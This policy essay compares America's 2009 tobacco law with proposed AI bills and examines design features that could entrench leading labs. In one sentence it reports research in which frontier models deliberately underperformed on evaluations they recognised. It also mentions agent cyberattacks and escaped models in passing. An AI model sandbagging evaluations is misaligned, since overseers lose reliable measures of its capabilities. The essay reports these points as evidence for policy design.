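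One way to check the staffer's suggestion is to compare what a lab asks for with what it already does. Anthropic promised outside evaluators continuing access before it asked Congress to require such access, which fits the staffer's account. But it also wants a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one, and that period is much longer than Anthropic's own, which does not fit.

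A burden that a lab accepts while its competitors do not, such as Anthropic's delay of its next main training run, is better evidence of real concern. But such steps also improve a company's reputation, which matters to a firm about to sell shares. Whatever a company's motive, a rule it backs can shut out its rivals or end up hurting the company itself.

Companies' public statements may also overstate their support for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, note that many companies that favour it in public are much less supportive in private.

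### A worked example

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The update depends on how much more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 200 proposed rules, 100 would entrench the leading companies and 100 would not. The leaders support 80 of the entrenching rules and 40 of the others, so a rule they support has a 67% chance (80 out of 120) of entrenching them.

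Now suppose that small rivals oppose 80% of the entrenching rules and 50% of the others, whether or not the leaders support them. Of the 120 rules that the leaders support, small rivals would then oppose 64 that entrench and 20 that do not. The chance that a rule entrenches, if the leaders support it and small rivals oppose it, rises to 64 out of 84, or 76%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

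| Assumption changed | Chance of entrenchment if leaders support the rule | Chance if small rivals also oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 76% |
| Only 20% of proposed rules entrench | 33% | 44% |
| Leaders support 70% of the harmless rules | 53% | 65% |
| Leaders support 20% of the harmless rules | 80% | 86% |
| Small rivals oppose 75% of the harmless rules that leaders support | 67% | 68% |

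The third row is probably closest to AI in 2026. Most of the leading labs now ask for some kind of federal law, and several fear a patchwork of state laws or a harsher law after an accident. If they would support almost any moderate rule, we can learn little about a particular rule from their support. Support is more informative when one leader backs a rule that its equals oppose, as Philip Morris did in 2009 and Anthropic did over the Massachusetts proposal.

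The last row does not assume that small rivals form their views independently. If they distrust whatever the leaders endorse, their opposition partly repeats the first piece of evidence, and counting it in full would exaggerate the risk. Small firms may also oppose most rules because complying costs money.

The example is also limited because it treats entrenchment as yes-or-no. A rule that adds 2% to a challenger's spending would count the same as one that keeps its product off the market for years. The example also doesn't account for whether the rule shuts out established rivals or firms that have not yet entered the market.

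### Rules that the leaders did not ask for

In the first version of the example, the leaders do not support 80 rules, and 20 of those entrench them anyway. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, offers a real test of whether that can happen. It limits how companies collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Google and Facebook, which together took 56% of the world's spending on digital advertising, did not push for the law.

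In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly, so an outsider can see which ones a site uses. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, starting just before the law took effect, using a connection that appeared to come from France.

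A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5. Sites mostly kept the big ones. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, calculated from each supplier's share of all links between sites and suppliers, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%. Without Google and Facebook it would have fallen by 6%.

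Customers chose the suppliers, so the theory of raising rivals' costs does not fully explain this result. A website that shares data with a careless supplier takes on legal risk, so it may prefer a large supplier it trusts to comply. It may also think the large supplier's product is better. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites that asked visitors for consent and sites that did not, which suggests that visitors' choices were not the cause. Similarly, if the law made it risky to rely on an unaudited AI model, a hospital or bank might choose a well-known lab's model even though the law exempted smaller developers from audits.

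Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Websites used as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration had returned to its old level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could safely add suppliers again. A strictly enforced law might have had a longer-lasting effect.

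The researchers had no unaffected group for comparison because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved. The drop in the first week is still convincing, since three quarters of it happened within days of the deadline. The later figures are less certain because they combine the law's effect with existing growth in the use of suppliers. If entrenchment means a lasting advantage, only the advertising result comes close to showing it.

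*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied the entry of new apps, using quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from mid-2016 to late 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018. The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, but launches of new apps fell by 47%.

Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the law would have deterred mainly the failures. It seems to have deterred successes almost as often, so Janßen and colleagues concluded that users had lost many apps they would have valued. Using a model of how people choose between apps, they estimated the long-run loss at about a third of the benefit consumers get from the market.

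A 2022 reply from the University of Oxford attributed the disappearing apps to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, then carried out the first large clean-up in the store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, much as it had before.

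Janßen and colleagues found that 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after GDPR took effect, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. They took this as a sign that the law's effects reached beyond Europe. A worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern, which is a strong objection to attributing the 42% figure to the law.

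The evidence for a fall in launches is stronger, because launches on Apple's store also dropped by about half. But launches began falling on both stores before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were planning ahead or because the market was filling up. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The law evidently deterred some launches, but the survey does not confirm that it halved them.

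So a law can favour large companies, at least for a while, even if they didn't ask for it. The size of these effects does not carry over directly to AI, because the GDPR applies to a lone app developer as well as to Google, while most of the AI proposals exempt small firms.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, a law-review article that cites the app study, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents because lawmakers depend on the largest companies for technical knowledge. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. The legislature hurriedly passed it to head off a stricter ballot measure financed by a property developer. Industry groups lobbied to shape the law rather than kill it, and in its own assessment the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Dickinson accepts that the law also gave users more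 rights.

He would let courts apply general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, to new technology. That works better for deceptive advertisements than for catastrophes, because courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. And if lawmakers must always depend on the industry, as he says, his argument counts against almost every technology law, so it can't be used to tell which ones entrench incumbents.

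### How the two markets differ

Marlboro's share of the American cigarette market has fallen by only about two points since 2009, although the market has shrunk by more than half. The lead in AI is much less stable. The best public model has come from different companies at different times, the cost of matching a given model falls quickly, and the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so a modest compliance cost is unlikely to give anyone a lasting advantage.

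Delay is more dangerous in AI than in tobacco because AI models go out of date much faster. Cigarettes hardly change, so one is still worth selling after years of waiting for the FDA. An AI model held back for as long as an average FDA review would be more than a year out of date. Even a short delay could matter if it fell only on challengers. If the leader had already passed a three-month review, a challenger three months behind would be six months behind by the time it passed its own.

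Exemptions for existing products would be worth less to AI labs than to tobacco companies. Philip Morris can keep selling its old Marlboros indefinitely, but an AI lab has to replace its best model within months to keep its customers.

Open-weight models limit what closed labs can charge, much as small makers of discount cigarettes limit what Philip Morris can charge for Marlboro. A customer who finds a closed model too expensive can run a slightly older open one. A rule that made it impractical to publish open-weight models would remove that limit, even if it cost the closed labs as much as anyone else. A rule's effect on these models may therefore matter more for competition than what any lab spends on compliance.

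Entering the AI frontier is also expensive without regulation. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That argument is sound for a billion-dollar run, since $20 million of compliance work would add 2% to its cost. But if training a comparable model came to cost $100 million, the same compliance work would add 20%. The argument weakens as training gets cheaper, unless the law exempts cheaper models. It also doesn't apply to companies that adapt existing models, because they can enter the market for very little money.

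In early 2024, another expert thought that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The leading labs now have large revenues to protect, so this reason no longer holds.

The evidence of harm also differs. By 2009 nobody seriously disputed that smoking kills. The proposed AI rules mainly concern catastrophes that have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Regulators therefore have fewer independent facts and depend more on what the labs tell them, which gives the labs more influence over the rules. The results are also harder to judge. Governments can measure smoking every year, but if no AI catastrophe occurs, nobody will know whether the rules prevented one.

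Cigarettes mostly kill the people who smoke them, while an escaped model or an AI-assisted weapon could kill people who have never used AI. The case for checking a product before release is therefore stronger for the most dangerous models than it was for new cigarettes.

On the other hand, mistaken caution does more harm in AI. Keeping a new cigarette off the market hardly hurt smokers, but a rule that kept out a better AI model could delay medical research, cheaper software or help for people who cannot afford a professional. The app study attempts to measure this kind of loss, and even if its estimate is much too high, a missing brand of cigarettes causes no comparable loss. This strengthens the case for keeping the AI market open and for limiting strict review to models that might cause a catastrophe.

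### Research on influence over AI policy

Wei and colleagues counted a policy as captured only if industry influence had produced it and it went against the public interest, so lobbying alone did not count as capture. They held their interviews in January and February 2024, before the fight over California's SB 1047, and did not invite anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

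The experts worried most about weak rules or none at all. Only three of the 17 discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those three were the sceptics about regulatory barriers. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned direct lobbying. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and the researchers drew part of it from people they knew of, so the results are evidence of what informed observers feared but don't measure how often capture happens.

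In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials and publicly playing down risks, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had already gathered on the subject, and 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits.

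Birhane and colleagues found that, outside public relations, the most common mechanisms were ignoring existing laws and stretching their meaning, particularly on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most common justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. These are the tactics of companies trying to avoid rules. The list also includes dominant firms setting standards for everyone else, but they did not emphasise it.

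The figure of 249 is a count of reported tactics, not captured laws, and the researchers did not try to measure whether any tactic worked. Identifying the tactics also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. News coverage may also favour open conflict with regulators over proposals that look helpful but would burden a competitor.

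Neither study rules out entrenchment, but both suggest that, at least until 2025, the more common danger was that AI companies would weaken or escape regulation. The dispute over Anthropic's leaked draft fits this pattern, since safety advocates complained mainly that the draft was too weak.

### Using the comparison against safety rules

People draw opposite lessons from tobacco, partly because they have different decades in mind. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, look back to the 1950s, when cigarette companies paid for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They argue that technology companies influence research and journalism in similar ways. For example, the number of grants Google gave European news organisations rose from 22 to 276 in a year while the EU was pursuing the company, and fell after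 the disputes ended. They conclude that governments need strong laws.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts from the same period but contrasts tobacco executives, who called for more research into present harms, with AI executives, who talk about future disasters. He argues that the talk of disasters draws attention away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. His evidence is mostly timing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He has no internal documents like those that revealed Philip Morris's plans, and the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents have since made some of the dangers less speculative.

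The 2009 law supports a different argument, that industry backing should make people suspicious of a rule. The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*, a column published after Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, suggested that the industry's own demand for regulation could be the worst reason to adopt it. Industry demand is a poor reason to adopt a rule, but it is not a reason to reject one either. If it were, a lab could block any bill it disliked by endorsing it.

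A rule can also entrench incumbents and still do more good than harm. If a rule would prevent $5 billion of harm and cost the public $2 billion through weaker competition, it would be worth passing even if entrenchment were certain. A version that achieved the same safety without the $2 billion cost would be better.

Those who allege regulatory capture often have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes make the charge because it serves them, and that it can be premature while a debate is ongoing. Critics such as R.J. Reynolds and Cohere may still be right, but their commercial interests make their opposition weaker evidence of capture than it looks.

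Support from people with no commercial stake is a useful check on whether a rule entrenches the leaders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that independent safety groups back 30% of rules that entrench the leaders and 60% of those that do not. Their support would lower the probability of entrenchment in the worked example from 76% to 62%. Entrenchment would still be more likely than not, and independent groups can disagree, as the anti-smoking movement did over the 2009 law.

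## Which design features would repeat or avoid the tobacco pattern?

A bill's clauses are better evidence of its effect than the names of its supporters. In the tobacco law, a few clauses caused most of the harm to competition, and some of those did little for public health. An AI law could leave out clauses like these with almost no loss of safety. With other clauses, lawmakers would have to choose between safety and an open market.

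### Exemptions for products already on sale

Every tobacco product on sale on 15 February 2007 was exempt from the review that later products had to pass. An AI law that exempted models released before a certain date would favour the leading labs, which have the most models on sale, but only for the few months until those models went out of date.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains a limited version of this exemption. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so models already on sale need no report. But a large developer's safety framework must cover all its frontier models, including those already on sale.

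The definition of "new" may matter more than the date. Under the tobacco law, changing one ingredient turned an old cigarette into a new product. The FRONTIER Act counts only significant changes in deployment, such as publishing a model's weights, that call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the detailed criteria. If a law required permission for every small change, a developer might leave a known flaw in an old model to avoid a review.

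If an exemption ended all at once, the regulator would have to review every existing model in the same few weeks, much as the FDA received more than 3,000 reports just before its 2011 deadline. A one-year exemption would spread out the work. It would reduce safety only a little, because the labs would have replaced most of the exempt models by the end of the year, but the government would still need emergency powers over the rest.

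### Permission before release

The FDA kept new tobacco products off the market until it approved them, which took years. The AI equivalent is approval regulation, under which a company cannot sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has judged it safe based on experiments.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed version, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. American commercial aviation had recorded only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication. A company planning to train a model above a large compute threshold would first need permission. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would propose an experiment to test each one. The company would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set the conditions of use.

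Aircraft are an easier case than AI models because engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell made a similar point about drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that approval fits frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, and many companies share responsibility for how a model behaves in use. They hoped that experience with lighter rules and better tests would reduce these problems.

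The best argument for approval is that it could protect careful companies from less careful competitors. The physician and scientist Emilia Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that before the FDA reviewed drugs, companies that tested their products carefully lost ground to those that did not. Mandatory testing removed that disadvantage, and she thinks it could do the same for AI labs that now race each other to release models.

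Javorsky also writes that the cost of approval keeps many small and medium-sized companies from developing drugs on their own, so they depend on large ones to invest in them or buy them. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She attributes this partly to regulators, who are blamed for bad drugs but get little credit for good ones. Small AI companies already depend on large technology firms for money and computing power, and a long approval process would deepen that dependence.

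Duties to test and report cost a newcomer much less than a requirement to get permission before release, because it can sell its model while it complies. But a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Lawmakers could require permission only when tests find a dangerous capability, so that most challengers would never have to wait. This depends on tests that models cannot fool. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which frontier models deliberately did worse on evaluations that they recognised.

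### Vague standards and missed deadlines

The tobacco law's test, "appropriate for the protection of the public health", gave applicants little idea of what evidence would be enough, and the FDA took an average of 507 days to reach decisions that the law required within 180. The FRONTIER Act's test is equally vague. It weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Established labs would gain from this vagueness because they can afford to keep asking the regulator and the evaluators what they want.

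The vagueness would do less harm than it did in tobacco, because a developer can release its model while the evaluator is still reviewing it. The emergency orders are also more precise than the FDA's refusals were. An order must state the facts behind it, the conditions for lifting it, and any repair that would make the model acceptable. The government has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.

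A more specific test would help newcomers plan, but it could miss dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. Anthropic's leaked draft, for example, sets a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. That is easy to understand, but it leaves out a model that would probably harm 40 people.

Deadlines matter only if something happens when the regulator misses them. When the FDA missed a deadline, a tobacco company that had filed too late for a provisional report just kept waiting. *Certified Safe* recounts that under the 1938 US drug law, by contrast, an unsafe drug could go on sale if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to accept the evidence for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children, mostly abroad.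 In 1962 Congress extended the review period to 180 days.

An AI law could let a developer release a model when the regulator misses its review deadline, but only if an independent evaluator has found no serious danger. A slow regulator could then delay only the models that an evaluator had not cleared, though safety would depend more on the evaluator.

### Fixed costs and fees scaled to size

Under the tobacco law, user fees rise with a company's market share but the cost of an application does not, which favours large companies.

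The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of the registration system, but it does not specify how to divide that cost among them. The fees would probably be small. Audits and evaluations would cost far more, and if the government published standard tests for everyone to use, that cost would fall most for the smallest firms.

Fines also need to scale with a firm's size. The bill's maximum fine for breaking its reporting and evaluation duties is $1 million a day for each violation. A violation lasting a whole year would cost a lab that earned $30 billion about 1.2% of its yearly revenue, while a start-up that earned $10 million would lose a year's revenue in ten days. Anthropic's June framework would tie fines to worldwide revenue, which would be fairer to small firms and cost large ones more. But a fine based only on revenue would be very small for a lab that had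 spent billions of investors' money on a dangerous model and sold nothing. A law could scale fines to revenue or spending, whichever was higher.

### Size thresholds and who may move them

Small tobacco manufacturers got extra time for some duties but had to file the same applications as Philip Morris. Most AI proposals treat small firms better by exempting them from the expensive duties altogether. Costs therefore jump at the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a lab needs an auditor once its spending passes $1 billion over three years.

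The jump is probably too small to stop a company from growing, but it could make selling itself to a larger lab slightly more attractive, because the buyer already has the staff and auditors. The bill counts affiliates, so a large company could not escape the duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

Mehta proposes to avoid such jumps by borrowing from bank regulation, where a bank's required safety cushion grows with the riskiness of its assets. He would estimate the damage that a misaligned model could do, a quantity he calls effective compute-at-risk:

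compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system and the most widely used model in the industry. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and scores 1 on both. A challenger trains an equally autonomous model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but its reach is only 0.02. Multiplying compute, autonomy and reach gives the challenger a figure of 6 × 10²⁴, about 170 times lower than the leader's, although its compute is only about three times lower. Requirements based on this figure would rise gradually as the challenger gained customers.

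The reach term is the weak point, because a model with few users could still escape or help to build a weapon. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. A minimum of 0.1 would raise the challenger's figure fivefold. He designed the measure for models that labs use internally, and his numbers for autonomy and reach would be estimates that labs with good lawyers could dispute.

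He would also base requirements on recent averages, so that a lab could not avoid them by staying just under a threshold on a particular day. Dangerous test results would still tighten the rules immediately. He would add a tier for labs so widely used that their failure would harm the whole sector, as bank regulators do for the largest banks.

A regulator's power to move thresholds can help either leading labs or their smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds can only rise, so leading labs could not get the regulator to extend the rules to smaller rivals, but the safety risk would grow as training got cheaper. A law could instead let the regulator lower the compute threshold only for models that had shown a dangerous capability in tests, so small labs with harmless models would stay exempt.

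### Who licenses, picks and pays evaluators

Tobacco companies paid for the FDA's reviews but could not choose the reviewers. This gave the tobacco law better protection against lenient reviews than most of the AI proposals have, since under those proposals labs hire the private evaluators who review them.

The FRONTIER Act would at least license the evaluators of the very largest developers. An evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. According to Bot Mutiny, evaluators under Anthropic's leaked draft would only register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves.

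Both bills would let labs pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that earns $10 million a year from a lab and hopes to keep the contract for five years would still have a reason to please the lab, because it could lose up to $50 million if the lab ended the contract.

Anthropic itself warned in its June framework against "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluators. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, then randomly assign the highly rated ones to labs, particularly when the stakes are high. The draft the company showed to Congress let labs pay evaluators directly instead of through the industry fund suggested in the framework.

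Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, similarly separate paying evaluators from choosing them. AI companies would pay into a ring-fenced fund, and an administrator would distribute the money to evaluators. If a company disputed a finding, the administrator would use a protected reserve within the fund to hire a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. A separate authority would settle disputes over access to information. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a lab would gain nothing by withholding documents.

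A fund could also solve the problem of fixed costs. If three leaders spend $20 billion each and two challengers spend $1.2 billion each, splitting a fund of $100 million a year equally would cost every company $20 million. Splitting it in proportion to spending would cost each leader about $32 million and each challenger $1.9 million, or 0.16% of each company's spending. The leaders would pay for most of the evaluation of their competitors, just as Philip Morris and Reynolds help to pay for reviews of e-cigarettes.

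Random assignment would sometimes replace an evaluator that knew a lab well with one that didn't, and few people have the necessary skills. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified people overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors, who share social networks and ideas about which risks matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the labs they audit, and limits on selling other services to those labs. It would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company but only require others on the team to disclose theirs, because excluding everyone with a financial tie could leave too few auditors.

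A shortage of evaluators would hurt challengers most, because the leading labs can outbid them. Overly strict independence rules could therefore help the leaders, though lax rules would make the evaluations worthless. The FRONTIER Act tries to attract evaluators by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small firms could then enter the business without ruinously expensive insurance, but they would have less reason to be careful.

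States have started to build this market. Kalkar and colleagues list a California law from September 2026 that lets a state agency designate qualified evaluators but does not require AI companies to hire one. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. That benefit could become a modest barrier to entry, since a hospital might prefer a certified supplier and a start-up might not be able to afford certification.

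Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these rules concern only catastrophic risks at the largest labs. They want evaluators to study ordinary uses too, such as software that screens job applicants, and to repeat an evaluation when a developer updates its model. Their plan would give hospitals and employers more useful information. It would also cover many small firms that the catastrophic-risk bills exempt, and repeated evaluations would cost those firms the most. To limit the burden, the plan would require evaluators only for high-risk uses.

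### Tightening the rules on products already on sale

In more than 17 years, the FDA has not brought into force any standard of its own for the contents of cigarettes, so it has not made established brands change what they contain. An AI regulator would need stronger powers over models already on sale, because a lab can discover a dangerous ability months after release.

The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The requirements would apply to both new models and those already on sale. The department could order an extra evaluation at any time, and could stop the sale of a model already in use by emergency order. But outside an emergency, the bill does not let the department order a particular safeguard for a model that is less safe than it should be. Anthropic's June framework offers an intermediate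 step, a ban on releasing further models until a lab has corrected its violations. That would hurt a leading lab more than most fines, because its old models would soon be obsolete.

Under the leaked draft, the government would have to persuade a court before acting. Anthropic compared this to urgent action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace inspectors can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, and that the government's only source of information inside a lab would probably be the evaluator the lab had picked.

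*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma that makes it valuable to give regulators powers early. When a technology is young, governments can still change it but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Tobacco was already at that late stage when its regulators began work. Weak powers over AI would favour whichever lab had the most customers when the danger became clear. Leaving early powers out of the bills would harm safety more than almost any other change to them.

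The government could also misuse the power against a company it disliked. Rules that hold equally capable models to the same standard reduce this danger without weakening the power.

### Preemption without the power to update

The tobacco law stopped states from setting their own product standards but let the FDA write new federal ones, a power it then failed to use. Anthropic's leaked draft went further by combining preemption with no power to update the federal standards. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, as saying that a law that preempts state rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

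The FRONTIER Act lets the department update what safety frameworks must contain, but under the July text neither the department nor the states could extend such duties to models below the thresholds. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but concluded that as written it would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption.

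*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn’t Introduced Yet* points out that the June draft did not specify what would happen if judges struck down part of it. By default, the rest of a law survives. Companies could argue that the duty to publish safety information violates their freedom of speech, and if they won, states would lose their powers without any federal duties in return. The July text has the same gap, which one sentence could close by ending the preemption of state law if courts struck down the federal duties.

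Weak federal rules that blocked state ones would benefit all AI developers, whereas the tobacco cut-off date protected old brands. But such preemption can still favour the leaders by locking in rules they already follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign laws, found that modest state rules modelled on industry practice had passed, while the strictest proposals had failed. A federal law that copied the modest rules and blocked any others would require the leaders to change almost nothing, while newcomers would still have to set up the procedures.

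Dropping preemption altogether would also hurt newcomers, because 50 different state laws would cost them more than one federal law. Anthropic's June framework would limit preemption to the exact subjects Congress chose to regulate, leave other state claims alone, and give companies no immunity for complying with the federal rules. This would keep most of the benefit of a single rule and lose much less safety than broader preemption.

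### Companies that ignore the rules

In the e-cigarette market, small firms that obeyed the FDA lost customers to manufacturers that never applied. An AI law could produce the same result if it applied in practice only to labs with American offices.

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that operates in interstate or foreign commerce, so a foreign lab has the same legal duties as an American one. But the government could hardly collect $1 million a day from a company with no American assets. Open-weight models are even harder to control, and Javorsky concedes that regulating them would be nearly impossible. She thinks this is less of a problem than it sounds because only a handful of companies can afford to build the most powerful models. Her argument is less reassuring now that open models have narrowed the gap with those models.

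The government could put the duty on companies within its reach, such as cloud providers that rent out computers and businesses that use AI. A cloud provider threatened with fines might drop every open-weight model. Closed labs would gain from this, much as Altria and Reynolds would gain from state registries that keep other vapes out of shops. *Certified Safe* instead recommends better tracking of the computing power that companies use for training. This would burden the owners of large data centres, who can afford it, but it would miss any dangerous model trained on untracked computers.

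A ban on publishing model weights would remove the closed labs' cheapest competition, but without one, someone could release a dangerous model that nobody could withdraw. A rule limited to models with proven dangerous abilities would give up the least competition. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way. Publishing weights can count as a substantial modification under the Act, which would require the developer to publish a report when it releases them, but not to get anyone's consent.

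### Antitrust exemptions

Cigarette makers may have coordinated their prices after the 1998 settlement, and the 2009 law gave them no exemption from antitrust rules. The FRONTIER Act gives AI labs no exemption either. A separate bill would exempt cooperation on safety. That exemption would do little harm to competition if it covered only shared warnings, but much more if it covered release dates.

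Mehta gives a good reason for labs to share reports of broken safeguards, which is that someone who breaks one lab's safeguards may be able to use the same method on similar systems elsewhere before those labs notice. His plan would send the reports to a government clearing house, which would pass them to working groups independent of the lab concerned. This would provide most of the safety benefit without private meetings between competitors.

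Some cooperation between labs could protect both security and market position. Anthropic's June framework would set up channels for labs to warn the government and one another about unauthorised distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). A hostile state can use distillation to steal from a lab, but a rival can also use it to catch up cheaply.

Without an antitrust exemption, labs could not agree to pause together in an emergency without legal risk. Congress could instead order the pause, or allow fixed-term agreements that a regulator had approved and small labs were free to join. Either option would take longer than a direct agreement between chief executives, but it would keep the labs from dividing up the market.

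### Expiry dates and reviews of competition

The tobacco law has no expiry date, and its 2007 cut-off still determines which cigarettes need permission. Most major parts of the June House draft, including preemption, the transparency duties and the federal testing centre, would have expired after three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that a system meant to be comprehensive could work if the government had to dismantle it so soon. The July text has no expiry date.

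An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a rule that has protected incumbents. It also gives leading firms another chance to rewrite or kill the rule, at a time when small rivals may not have the money to lobby. Even established regulatory systems can be rewritten. Mehta notes that American officials tightened the rules for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026. Safety would suffer least if the preemption clause expired but the safety duties stayed in force, and states could then act if Congress did nothing.

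A required review is a cheaper safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on competition among evaluators, but not on whether the rules are reducing competition among AI developers. A review of developers could compare compliance costs as a share of spending for large and small labs, count the firms that entered the market or sold themselves after crossing a threshold, and record how long each waited for a decision. For tobacco, FDA figures revealed the delays within four years, although Congress never changed the cut-off date.

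### Is some concentration worth the price?

Some people would accept fewer AI labs in exchange for safer ones. *Certified Safe* treats the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator can examine each one closely. Fewer competitors may also feel less pressure to rush. And if each lab had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9.6% with ten labs and 3% with three.

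The calculation assumes that each remaining lab is as careful as before. If weaker competition or friendlier regulators let each lab's risk rise to 3.3%, three labs would be as dangerous as ten. The risks are also not independent, since labs that use similar methods may share the same weaknesses. When three labs serve the whole economy, one failure also affects far more people.

Concentration can also weaken the safeguards themselves. An evaluator with three possible clients risks losing much of its business if it offends one, and a government may hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks depend on. In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan objects that OpenAI's blueprint treats AI mainly as a matter of national security, with the state doing most of the work and the leading labs remaining indispensable partners. Javorsky lists the concentration of power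 in a few companies among the dangers of AI, alongside cyberattacks and disinformation.

The case for accepting market concentration is strongest for rules that require permission to release the most dangerous models or limit publication of their weights. These rules could exclude competitors, but they could also prevent irreversible harm. The case is much weaker for exemptions for old products, missed deadlines, flat fines and evaluators that labs choose. These favour the leading labs without making anyone safer, so a legislator who cares only about safety has no reason to keep them.

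### The features in three texts

The table compares the tobacco law with the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the draft that Anthropic showed to Congress. "Not reported" marks points that press accounts of the draft did not cover.

| Feature | Tobacco Control Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Leaked Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for products already on sale | Yes, with no end date | Only from release reports | Not reported |
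| Permission before release | Yes | No | No |
| Vague standard | Yes | Yes | No, a narrow one |
| Slow decisions keep products off the market | Yes | No | No |
| Fees scaled to size | Yes, but not application costs | Left to the regulator | Not reported |
| Exemption of small firms from the costliest duties | No | Yes | Not reported |
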